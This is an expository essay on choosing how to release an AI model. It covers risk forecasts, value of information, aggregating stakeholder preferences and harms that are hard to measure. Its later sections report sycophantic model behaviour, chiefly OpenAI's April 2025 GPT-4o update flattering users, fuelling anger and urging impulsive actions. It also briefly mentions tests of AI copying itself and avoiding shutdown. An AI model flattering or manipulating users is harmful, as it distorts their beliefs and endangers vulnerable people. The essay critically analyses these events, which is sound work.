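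Experts also forecast total losses from cybercrime in a May and June 2026 survey, part of a regular series, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Americans reported nearly \$21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected losses of \$46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and \$70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least \$93 billion in the rapid case.

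The \$24 billion gap gives a rough idea of how much more cybercrime faster AI progress might bring, but it would not help much in choosing between B and C. Many respondents expected most of the growth to come from deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, while the company is worried about break-ins. The total also covers every AI system in use, and the company needs to know what its own model would add.

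### Why some disagreements last

The biology panel moved closer together after seeing a trial. People who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity have found it much harder to converge. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about this and 11 who were not to work on the question for eight weeks. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

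The sceptics and the worried participants disagreed even though each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They also agreed about some important facts. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100.

The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

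A better question might not exist. If one answer would bring the two sides together, and both could already guess the likely answer, they would probably have moved closer before hearing it. The two groups were also looking for different evidence. The worried participants cared most about progress in making AI do what people intend, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or AI systems harmfully seeking power. Many tests that would reassure one side would therefore not change the other side's view.

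The dispute was partly about what counts as evidence. Sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried participants pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. In the online discussion of the results, one reader suggested that people who predict something unprecedented have to rely on theory. Another replied that a complicated argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. That is a reasonable worry, but people who forecast well on questions that resolve within a few years may not do as well on questions about 2100.

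Averaging is especially unhelpful here. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric average, which some analysts prefer for numbers of very different sizes, is about 1.5%. In Jones's second model, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for faster growth if $\gamma$ is 2, so the choice of average would decide whether to go ahead. Reporting both groups' figures and saying which decisions depend on the difference would be more honest.

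The size of the gap depends partly on the question. When the institute asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or \$100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. A company that mainly needs to prepare for accidents of that size can act without resolving the disagreement about extinction.

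In the 2026 survey, experts' estimates of the risk also depended on the speed of AI progress. The experts include leading AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Their median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Watching how fast AI improves should therefore change many experts' estimates, but it might raise them all together and leave the experts as far apart as before.

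### When more testing is worth the wait

The adversarial collaboration ranked questions by how much the answers would change people's beliefs, but a company deciding whether to delay a release needs to know whether an answer would change its decision. A test can't improve that decision if the company would release option C whatever the result.

Decision analysts call this improvement the value of information. If a test can give results $r$ and the company then picks the best option $a$, the test is worth

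$$\sum_r P(r)\, \max_a E[V(a) \mid r] \;-\; \max_a E[V(a)]$$

The first term is how well the company expects to do if it waits for the result, and the second is how well it expects to do if it chooses now.

The head of safety worries that a vetted team will leak access to criminals. Under option C, a leak would lead to 20 extra incidents, which would be as bad as losing 100 million tasks, at 5 million per incident. Leaving out dependence, B is worth 60 million tasks and C is worth 64 million without a leak, so C is better only if the chance of a leak is below 4%. The head of safety prefers B because they think the chance is 10%, while the head of sales thinks it is 1% and prefers C.

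They could order a security audit of the vetted teams. Suppose first that the audit would reveal for certain whether a leak was coming. The head of safety sees a 90% chance that it would rule out a leak. She would then switch to C and gain 4 million tasks, so the audit is worth 3.6 million tasks to her. The head of sales sees a 1% chance that it would show a leak was coming. He would then switch to B and avoid losing 96 million tasks, so the audit is worth 0.96 million tasks to him.

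Real audits make mistakes. The table compares the perfect audit with one that catches 80% of leaks and wrongly fails 10% of safe groups, and with a questionnaire that catches 50% and wrongly fails 30%.

| Check | Worth to head of safety (million tasks) | Worth to head of sales (million tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect audit | 3.6 | 0.96 |
| Realistic audit | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Questionnaire | 0 | 0 |

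The questionnaire would change both people's beliefs but not their choices. If the teams passed, the head of safety would lower her estimate from 10% to about 7%, which is above 4%, so she would still choose B. If they failed, the head of sales would raise his from 1% to 1.7% and still choose C. If each week of delay loses the equivalent of 1 million tasks, a realistic week-long audit is worth the wait for her but not for him, and neither should wait for the questionnaire.

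Parry and colleagues collected the inputs for a similar calculation in biology. They asked their panel in advance how likely a major outbreak would be given different results from a repeated trial. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. A developer that would keep its strongest filter even at 0.3% doesn't need the trial to decide about the filter, but one that would loosen it at 0.3% and not at 0.7% has a good reason to wait for the results.

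Tests can be useful even when they can't affect a decision, such as by showing engineers how to improve a filter or giving outsiders a reason to trust the company. Those benefits count too, but the company should name them when it asks for a delay, so that nobody defends such a test as necessary for the decision.

### When the developer holds most of the evidence

A developer usually knows far more about its model than anyone else, but it also wants to sell the model. Relying on its staff for all the estimates in an elicitation would mean trusting the people with the most to gain, though excluding them would waste what they know. Jiang and colleagues recommend giving priority to impartial experts who aren't involved in the trial they are judging. An AI company could follow this advice by having its engineers brief the experts and answer their questions, and by recording the engineers' own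 estimates separately.

Breaking an estimate into parts helps here as well. In the cyber calculation for option B, the company knows best how often its filter fails. Police and security firms probably know more about how many criminal groups would attempt an attack, and the hospital's network manager knows how easily an attack on her network would succeed. If the company's total is much lower than the outsiders', both sides can see which of the four numbers accounts for the difference.

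Outside evaluators can also provide new facts. SecureBio's test made AI look more dangerous than most forecasters had expected, and Active Site's trial made it look less so. This is some reassurance that outside testing doesn't always favour the same side. Evaluators may also think of dangers that the developer missed, since Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

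Outside evaluators have limited independence. An evaluator who can test only the public version of a model can't tell how dangerous it would be without its filter, and one who relies on the developer for access may be reluctant to annoy it. If five outside experts base their estimates on the same company test report, any mistake in it will affect them all, so their agreement will be weak evidence that they are right. The company should let at least some of them run their own tests, and ask everyone, including its own staff, to write down a forecast before the results arrive.

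## What can be done when stakeholders want different things?

Suppose everyone in the release example now accepts the same forecasts. The head of sales, the head of safety and the hospital's network manager may still want different options because they care about different results. To see how much they disagree, the company asks each of them for the two numbers still missing from its scoring formula: the value, in millions of useful tasks, of avoiding one incident ($w$) and of reducing dependence by one level ($s$).

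Their answers, like the rest of the example, are invented. The network manager highly values lower dependence because she has seen hospital staff struggle when a computer system fails.

| Option | Head of sales ($w=2$, $s=1$) | Head of safety ($w=10$, $s=5$) | Network manager ($w=15$, $s=40$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Open, light filters | 71 | −37 | −202 |
| B. Open, strong filters | 69 | 25 | −100 |
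| C. Vetted users first | 67 | 39 | −76 |
| D. Delay for all | 49 | 13 | −107 |
| E. Vetted users only | 20 | 4 | −71 |

Only the differences between scores in the same column matter, and a minus sign has no special meaning. The dependence scale starts at 1, so even withholding the model from everyone would score −40 under the network manager's weights.

The company has already ruled out A because of its expected incidents and dropped D, which scores below C in every column. Of the three options left, the head of sales prefers B, the head of safety C, and the network manager E. C is the second choice of both the head of sales and the network manager. Choosing C would leave the head of sales 2 million tasks worse off than B would, and the network manager the equivalent of 5 million tasks worse off than E would. Choosing B would leave the network manager 29 million worse off, and choosing E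 would leave the head of sales 49 million worse off.

All three can therefore accept C without agreeing on the weights. The head of sales may feel he has compromised twice, since he would have chosen A if the company had no limit on incidents, but he scores C only 4 million below A.

The group may be able to do better than a compromise. Gregory recommends "logrolling", in which each person gives way on what matters less to them in return for getting what matters more. Suppose the company finds time to build the mode in which programmers write the first draft themselves, and adds it to option C. That lowers dependence to level 2 and loses 1 million tasks. To make up for the lost tasks, the company halves the vetted users' head start, which adds 5 million tasks and half an incident. The new option scores 71 for the head of sales, 43 for the head of safety and −39.5 for the network manager.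 All three prefer it to their favourite among B, C and E.

### Why the scores can't simply be added

C has the highest row total with 30, ahead of B with −6 and E with −47. To choose C on that basis, we would have to assume that a million tasks matters equally to all three people, and nothing they said shows that it does.

If $V_i$ is person $i$'s score for each option, the company could replace it with

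$$a_i V_i + b_i, \qquad a_i > 0$$

and that person would still make all the same choices. Doubling every number in the network manager's column would therefore describe her preferences just as well, but it would double her influence on the total.

Rescaling one person's scores can change the result. Suppose only the head of sales and the network manager were choosing, and only between B and E. The head of sales prefers B by 49 million tasks and the network manager prefers E by 29 million, so B wins by 20 million. If the company doubled her scores, E would win by 9 million. To justify either result, someone has to judge how her gain compares with his.

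The choice of C is much less sensitive to how the scores are weighted. The company would have to count the head of sales's scores 19 times as heavily as the other two people's before B tied with C, so it can defend C without claiming to know exactly how to compare the three people.

### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

A committee could avoid comparing how strongly its members feel by using only the order in which each member ranks the options. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are three or more options, no rule for combining these rankings can meet four reasonable conditions at once. The rule must produce a consistent group ranking whatever the members' rankings are. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how the members rank those two. Finally, no single member's preferences may always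 prevail.

Majority voting does not meet the first demand. Suppose the head of sales ranked the options B, C, E, the head of safety C, E, B, and the network manager E, B, C. Two of the three would prefer B to C, two C to E, and two E to B, so the majority preferences would form a cycle. If the company held two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, the chair could make any option win by choosing which pair to vote on first.

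The real rankings in the example don't cause this problem. C beats both B and E by two votes to one. The options run from most open to most restricted, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black, another economist, showed in 1948 that majority voting gives a consistent result for an odd number of voters whose preferences follow this pattern. Arrow proved that no rule works for every possible set of rankings, but a committee can still have one that works for the rankings it has.

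Asking people how strongly they feel is not, in general, enough to escape the theorem. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains unless the committee can also compare one person's gains and losses with another's.

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 starts from stronger assumptions and gets a more definite answer. He assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, chooses between gambles by maximising expected utility, and that they all use the same probabilities. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent too. It follows that the group's utility $W$ must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities $U_i$:

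$$W = \sum_i a_i U_i + b$$

The weights can all be positive if the group must also prefer one gamble to another whenever at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference.

This is a strong argument for adding, but it doesn't determine the weights $a_i$, so the company would still have to decide how much the network manager counts compared with the head of sales. The company would also need each person's utilities, which describe choices between gambles, and the scores in the table may not describe those choices.

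The assumption that stakeholders share the same probabilities also matters. Suppose a shareholder wants option A because she expects no incidents and large profits, and an opponent of AI wants it because he expects a disaster that will make the government close the company. They agree only because their forecasts differ, and at least one of them is wrong. A committee should therefore discuss its members' forecasts before it treats unanimity as a reason to go ahead.

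### When people exaggerate

If the company chooses the option with the highest total, its stakeholders have a reason to misstate their weights. The network manager prefers E, whose total is far below C's. If she claims that a level of dependence is worth 120 million tasks instead of 40 million, E's total becomes −207 and C's becomes −210, so the company would choose E.

The head of sales can't do the same for B. Even if he claims not to care about incidents at all, B leads C by only 6 million in his column. With the network manager's honest weights, C leads B by 38 million in the other two columns combined. The formula measures everything in tasks, so people can overstate a harm without limit but can't plausibly value it at less than nothing. If the company measured everything in avoided incidents instead, the head of sales could exaggerate the value of tasks without limit.

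The company can reduce this advantage by giving everyone 100 points to divide among the objectives, which puts a ceiling on exaggeration. Switching to votes won't remove the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, every voting rule without a dictator sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their ranking. (They set aside rules that involve chance.)

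Another safeguard is to check each person's weights against their other choices. Even the network manager's original weights rank no release (−40) above E (−71), although she told the company earlier that she preferred E. She may have exaggerated. But the formula treats every step on the dependence scale as equal, and going from level 2 to level 1 may matter less to her than going from level 3 to level 2. Or she may value the repairs that vetted users would make to flaws, which the table leaves out. The company should ask her which explanation is right before accusing her of exaggerating.

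People also have less reason to exaggerate when nobody adds up their answers. If the company uses the weights only to understand what each person wants, someone who gives a wildly high number will mostly just be asked to explain it.

### Consensus, advice or a map

Many public consultations aim for consensus, an option that everyone can accept. Consensus is valuable because people are less likely to sue over the decision or undermine it later. But a group that must reach consensus may avoid its hardest disagreements. Gregory notes that group members tend to conform even when the others are wrong, and to discuss what they all know instead of what only one or two of them know. If only the network manager understands hospital networks, a group in a hurry to agree may never hear her most useful points.

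Gregory and colleagues argue in their study of the Alouette River that seeking consensus can hinder insight and lead to worse policies. They prefer "decision aiding", which gives decision makers a clear account of the options, their likely results, and who supports or opposes each one and why. Gregory wants to show the range of concerns that a widely supported option would have to address, rather than make people's values agree.

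In the release example, an adviser could give the chief executive the dividing lines between B, C and E. She could still choose B, but she would know that this means valuing an avoided incident at less than 3 million tasks, and that two of the three people consulted disagree.

Gregory concedes that a structured process takes more time and money and may make consensus less likely, perhaps because people see more clearly what they are giving up. He doesn't consider a lack of consensus a problem if the decision maker understands why people support or oppose each option, though this is easier for the decision maker to accept than for the people who lose out.

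Multicriteria mapping does more to keep people's views separate. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex developed it in the 1990s and used it early on to study the dispute over genetically modified crops in Britain. An analyst interviews each participant separately. Participants choose their own criteria, may add options, give each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each criterion, and then weight the criteria. The analyst sets the resulting rankings side by side without averaging them into one.

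We can draw a simplified map of the release example with the weights above by varying the forecasts from 2 to 6 incidents for B, 0 to 4 for C, and 0 to 2 for E.

| Option | Head of sales | Head of safety | Network manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 65 to 73 | 5 to 45 | −130 to −70 |
| C | 63 to 71 | 19 to 59 | −106 to −46 |
| E | 18 to 22 | −6 to 14 | −86 to −56 |

Nobody rates another option clearly above C, because the head of sales's ranges for B and C overlap almost completely and the network manager's range for E lies inside her range for C. The head of sales and the head of safety both rate C clearly above E, since their worst scores for C are higher than their best scores for E. A single total score for each option would not have shown these overlaps and gaps.

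However, someone still has to choose an option after seeing the map. A chief executive who already wanted B could point out that the head of sales ranks it first. The map would at least make it obvious whose view she had followed and whose she had set aside.

### Does structure help?

The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. *Testing a Structured Decision Approach* (Arvai, Gregory and McDaniels, 2001) compared 14 groups of 7 to 10 people deciding how to protect salmon from hydroelectric power. Six groups discussed a set of alternatives in the conventional way, and eight started from their objectives. The researchers concluded that these eight made more thoughtful and better-informed decisions.

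Gregory reports that people in this research who received fuller information about values and trade-offs felt more stress. That may be unavoidable if the method makes them face choices they would otherwise have avoided. Two of the three researchers had been promoting structured methods for years, so an independent replication would be valuable.

When people want different things, it is hard to measure whether one decision is better than another, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. Wilson and Arvai (2006), in *Evaluating the Quality of Structured Environmental Management Decisions*, observed that the case for structured methods rested largely on what decision makers reported about their own behaviour. People who have spent a day on a careful exercise may think they chose well even if they didn't.

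The process can also influence people who took no part in it. In an experiment reported in Arvai's *Linking prescriptive and descriptive risk communication approaches for risk management* (2001), people supported a risk policy more when they read that it came from a structured process with public participation. They tended to be more satisfied with the process than with the decision. A company could therefore advertise its consultation to win support for a release that people would otherwise oppose.

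The largest practical test of structured decision making comes from British Columbia, Canada. In 1996 the province announced a review of how BC Hydro, its publicly owned electricity company, ran its dams. More water for fish usually meant less for generating power, and some people also wanted the water for drinking or rafting. Committees of residents, environmental groups, First Nations (Indigenous peoples), government agencies and BC Hydro used the method to compare plans for each group of dams. *Water for Power, Water for Nature* (Mattison, Nowlan and colleagues, 2014) reports that 22 of the 23 committees reached a consensus.

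The agreements took a lot of work. The Coquitlam River committee had 40 members and, together with its technical groups, held more than 70 meetings between 1999 and 2003. At one 12-hour session in 2001, every proposal had at least two members blocking it. The members broke the deadlock by agreeing to study how much water the fish needed and to test different flows. In 2003 they unanimously accepted a plan called "Share the Pain", which would cost BC Hydro \$1 million to \$2 million a year in lost revenue, though some had reservations. Because they could agree on an experiment and a date for reviewing it, they didn't have to resolve their conflict over values completely.

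The Cheakamus River committee failed after 25 meetings. Half of the 16 remaining members thought its performance measures gave too little credit to artificial side channels where fish could live. This objection came up only after the committee had agreed on the measures. Rafting companies joined late, missed much of the discussion of trade-offs, and refused to endorse the plan. A company that invites the network manager only after drafting its options could have similar trouble.

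A result of 22 out of 23 is impressive, but there was no comparison group of dams where committees deliberated without the method. Mattison was the provincial official who ruled on the plans, and one of his co-authors had sat on the Coquitlam committee. As of 2014, fish habitat had improved, but it was too early to tell whether fish numbers had risen as much as the models predicted.

The committees also had advantages that an AI company lacks. The province agreed to refund some of BC Hydro's licence fees to make up for lost electricity, which Mattison and colleagues expected to come to less than \$500 million over the life of the programme. This compensated the side that stood to lose most, but nobody compensates an AI company for delaying a release. Some participants also wanted to avoid lawsuits, and a limit on spending ruled out the most expensive proposals.

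The province also excluded some of the deepest grievances, leaving First Nations' claims over the original building of the dams and the flooding of their land to separate negotiations. According to a 2004 review that Mattison and colleagues cite, First Nations had doubts about the process but mostly didn't block consensus, because the plans improved on existing conditions. A consensus can therefore include people who think the agreement is only better than nothing.

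The province ran the process on 23 rivers but never on the Kootenay, partly because several private operators had dams there. The Kootenay is closer to the situation of competing AI companies than any of those 23 rivers.

### Who has a seat, and who has a veto?

A committee may miss the concerns of people it leaves out, but it may never reach a decision if it includes everybody. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) treats this as a basic dilemma in building AI systems. Developers need enough perspectives, and a wide enough spread of power, for people to trust the result, but they also need requirements and responsibilities that someone can carry out.

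In a later paper on environmental consultations, Gregory warns that inviting more people can silence them. Decision makers may collect long lists of concerns without sorting them, testing anyone's claims to expertise, or discussing the most controversial issues. An AI company that received 50,000 comments on a release could thank everyone without changing its plans. It might learn more from twelve well-chosen people who had time to question its engineers, but it would have to explain why it chose them.

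A stakeholder with a seat but no veto can try to persuade the others but cannot stop a decision. If the network manager means her weights literally and can veto any release, she would block all five original options, because each scores below −40 for her. The company would then have a strong reason to offer the improved version of C, which she scores at −39.5. If she had no veto, the company could release the original C and never build the first-draft mode that she wants.

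But a veto also favors whatever happens if talks fail. If that is no release, programmers lose a useful tool and nobody repairs the flaws that vetted users would have found. And if every hospital, bank and programmer had a veto, one of them with unusual priorities could block an option that almost everyone else wanted. A narrower veto might be more reasonable, such as letting an independent safety body stop a release that exceeds an agreed limit on incidents.

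Dobbe and colleagues argue for a form of dissent that doesn't require a veto. They say that what counts as "safe" is often vague, and that neither more data nor better mathematics can completely settle it. New disagreements can arise when developers define the problem, choose what the system will represent, train and test it, and put it into use, so a single consultation at the start would miss many of them. Developers should keep giving people ways to challenge the specification itself, and publicly explain how they have changed the system in response.

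This was already necessary in the release example, where the table has a column for refusals only because the programmer could still object after the company had finished its list of objectives.

Dobbe and colleagues also distinguish exit, the ability to stop using a system, from voice, the ability to influence it. A programmer who dislikes the model can switch to another unless he has become too dependent on it. The hospital can't exit, because criminals can use the model against it whether or not it is a customer. People in its position need a voice more than customers do, but a company has less commercial reason to listen to them.

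If people still disagree after all this, Dobbe and colleagues want developers to keep the option of not building the system. They don't say how much dissent would justify using it. Their framework is conceptual, and they haven't tested whether it produces safer systems. Permanent channels for dissent could also favour organised groups with time to keep objecting. A company could limit this by reopening a settled question only when someone brings new evidence or speaks for affected people who had no earlier chance to take part.

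Dobbe and colleagues recognise that channels inside a company aren't enough, and call for democratic oversight with "teeth", especially of systems that private companies and governments build. Under current company policies, boards and internal advisers can object to some releases, but outsiders have no comparable power.

British Columbia separated these roles. Its *Water Use Plan Guidelines* required a public report that recorded disagreements and the reasons for them. If a committee failed to agree, the dam's owner proposed a plan, but a provincial official decided whether to accept it. Before she takes part in a consultation, the network manager should ask who will decide if she and the company can't agree. If the consultation is purely voluntary, the company will probably decide.

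## What happens to harms that cannot be measured well?

The network manager prefers option E to option C because of the dependence column. This column is the hardest for the company to fill in because it has data only on earlier models. Suppose a director argues that a serious decision should use only numbers the company can defend, and deletes the column. The table shows the network manager's scores ($w = 15$, $s = 40$) before and after the deletion.

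| Option | With dependence | Without dependence |
|---|---|---|
| B. Open, strong filters | −100 | 20 |
| C. Vetted users first | −76 | 44 |
| E. Vetted users only | −71 | 9 |

E falls from first place to last, although nobody has learned anything new about it. Deleting the column gives the harm a weight of zero, just as setting $s$ to zero would. Zero is also a guess, though the director may think he has avoided making a doubtful one, and all three people the company consulted gave a higher figure.

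The head of sales and the head of safety rank E last with or without the dependence column, and B and C tie in that column. Deleting it therefore changes the favourite of only one person, the one who doesn't work for the company.

### Why some harms are hard to measure

Diffuse harms are spread so thinly over many people or a long time that no single event shows them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such harms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They had AI models rate each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, a conversation in which the chatbot assures someone he is right about a government plot has severe potential to distort his beliefs. Only 0.076% of conversations reached that level, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have a 47% chance of finding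 none. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations each day.

Other harms are delayed. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers test many safeguards only in short interactions, while the most severe harms may build up gradually. They cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His chats with ChatGPT contained harmful advice and 1,275 mentions of suicide, spread over months and many conversations. A test of any one conversation would have missed most of that pattern. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

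It can also be impossible to trace a harm to one system. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. If people become less willing to admit fault, nobody will be able to say which developer's model caused it.

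Even one company's records may not show what caused a trend. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations on which users had sent feedback, and found that potentially distorting conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether newer models were responsible or whether different people had started sending feedback.

Finally, some harms are wrongs, such as a breach of someone's rights, rather than quantities. If a stranger uses an AI model to make a sexual image of a woman without her consent, he wrongs her even if she never finds out and loses nothing. An AI company could count such images, but it couldn't make up for one by helping a thousand other people with their spreadsheets. Ziosi and colleagues report that discrimination and other human-rights harms are hard to estimate clearly, even on rough qualitative scales.

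Larger samples can reveal diffuse harms, and following users for longer can reveal delayed ones. An experiment that randomly assigns people to different models can show how each model affects them, but not how all the models together affect a society. More data helps much less when the harm is a wrong done to someone, because people can know everything about what happened and still have no number for how bad it was.

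### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a complaint that nobody had measured. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Engineers built many candidate versions of an update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, and tried these on a small share of users in a standard A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one version, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

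Before each launch, experienced staff also talk to the model in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought HH felt slightly off, but accounts differ on how clearly they explained why. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that these tests hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, concerns within the company were more specific than a sense that the model felt off.

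OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the company wasn't yet using that work in its launch decisions. Its formal safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do.

The people deciding therefore had to weigh good scores against a few colleagues' impressions. They released HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. The new version flattered people, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

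In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

In the release example, the director gave a harm a weight of zero. OpenAI's omission was worse, because flattery also raised the scores that the company did measure. Suppose a version's approval rating depends on how helpful it is ($h$) and how flattering it is ($f$):

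$$\text{approval} = h + b f, \qquad b > 0$$

A company that picks the version with the highest approval gives flattery a positive weight of $b$, so it counts the harm as a benefit.

Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured intentions straight after the chat, not whether anyone later apologised. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 people in total, and found that even one conversation with a flattering model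 reduced willingness to take responsibility.

Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that in ordinary use, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A developer that relies on such ratings to detect this harm may therefore reach the wrong conclusion, even with a very large sample.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would describe known limitations when announcing even small updates.

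Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the version the company restored after withdrawing HH was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back to an even earlier version because it would have lost measurable gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases.

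After releasing a less flattering model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates don't show how many of these people would have been unwell without ChatGPT.

In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says people come back because ChatGPT is useful, which is probably true of most of them. But HH also did well on daily returns, so that measure alone can't distinguish a useful model from a flattering one.

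### Should anyone put a price on such harms?

Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a legal scholar, made one of the best-known cases against cost-benefit analysis in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), an article on environmental protection. They argued that economists' prices for life, health and nature are implausible, since what people pay to avoid a small risk doesn't show what a life is worth. They also objected to totals that hide who gains and who loses, and to discounting, which gives future harms less weight. At 3% a year, a death in 50 years counts for less than a quarter of a death today.

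Critics' most relevant objection is that analysts tend to leave out benefits that have no price, much as a company's budget shows a filter's computing costs but not the attacks it prevents. Such an analysis can seem objective even though leaving out those benefits is a large value judgement.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, has defended cost-benefit analysis against such critics. He defends the standard figure of about \$10 million per death prevented as a guide to reducing small risks, as most regulation does, not as the price of a life. Regulators who refuse to use numbers still make trade-offs, but by intuition, and may give vivid dangers more attention than common ones. Precautions can also harm people, for example by keeping a useful medicine off the market. Sunstein accepts that analysts can't price everything, and in *The Limits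 of Quantification* (2014) he looks at what they can do when a benefit has no credible number.

Sunstein is right that refusing to value a harm doesn't keep it in the decision, as the director's deletion shows. But the GPT-4o episode supports Ackerman and Heinzerling's view that, in practice, unpriced harms tend to be left out. OpenAI's staff had discussed the problem, and the company still relied on the numbers it had. Anyone who uses cost-benefit analysis for AI therefore needs a way to make sure these harms are considered.

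### Break-even values, scales, stories and limits

One of Sunstein's tools is break-even analysis. Instead of estimating an unknown quantity, the company works out the value it must reach to change the preferred option. In the release example, E beats C when $w + s$ is more than 50. The network manager's $w$ is 15, so for her E wins only if a level of dependence is worth more than 35 million tasks. She said 40 million, which is just above that threshold. The head of safety would need a value above 40 million but said 5 million, and the head of sales would need one above 48 million but said 1 million. The company therefore doesn't need their exact values to tell that neither of them would switch to E.

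A break-even value is easier to judge if the company converts it into familiar terms, such as dollars per user. At \$2 of saved work per task, 35 million tasks are worth \$70 million. If option C would have 700,000 users (another invented figure), that comes to \$100 each. People could then ask whether staying at level 2 instead of level 3 is worth \$100 a year to a user. At level 2, going without the model only slows users down, while at level 3 they also make mistakes or leave work undone for up to two weeks.

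However, break-even analysis relies on the company's estimates of the levels. If the real gap between C and E is 0.8 of a level instead of one, the network manager's break-even point rises from 35 million to almost 44 million, and her 40 million is no longer enough. An average of \$100 per user can also hide a few people losing their careers. And the method is unsuitable for wrongs, because asking how many useful tasks would justify one sexual image made without consent treats the image as something a company could buy.

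A constructed scale at least keeps a harm in the comparison. Gregory describes a comparison of sites for hazardous waste in Washington state, in which a local Indian Nation accepted distance from known sacred sites as one measure of how well its culture would be preserved. Everyone preferred this measure to having none, though nobody thought it fully captured cultural identity. The example shows that people may be willing to compare options using only a rough measure.

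Severity scales can look more reliable than they are. Sharma and colleagues used an AI to rate conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of several problems, including dependence. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human rating except in the severe cases, which matter most.

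Whoever writes the levels also partly decides what counts as harm. Sharma and colleagues don't consider a lost skill disempowering in itself, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The company's scale in the release example puts a programmer who can no longer program without the model at level 4 out of 5. Two careful teams could therefore agree on what this programmer can do but disagree about whether he has been harmed.

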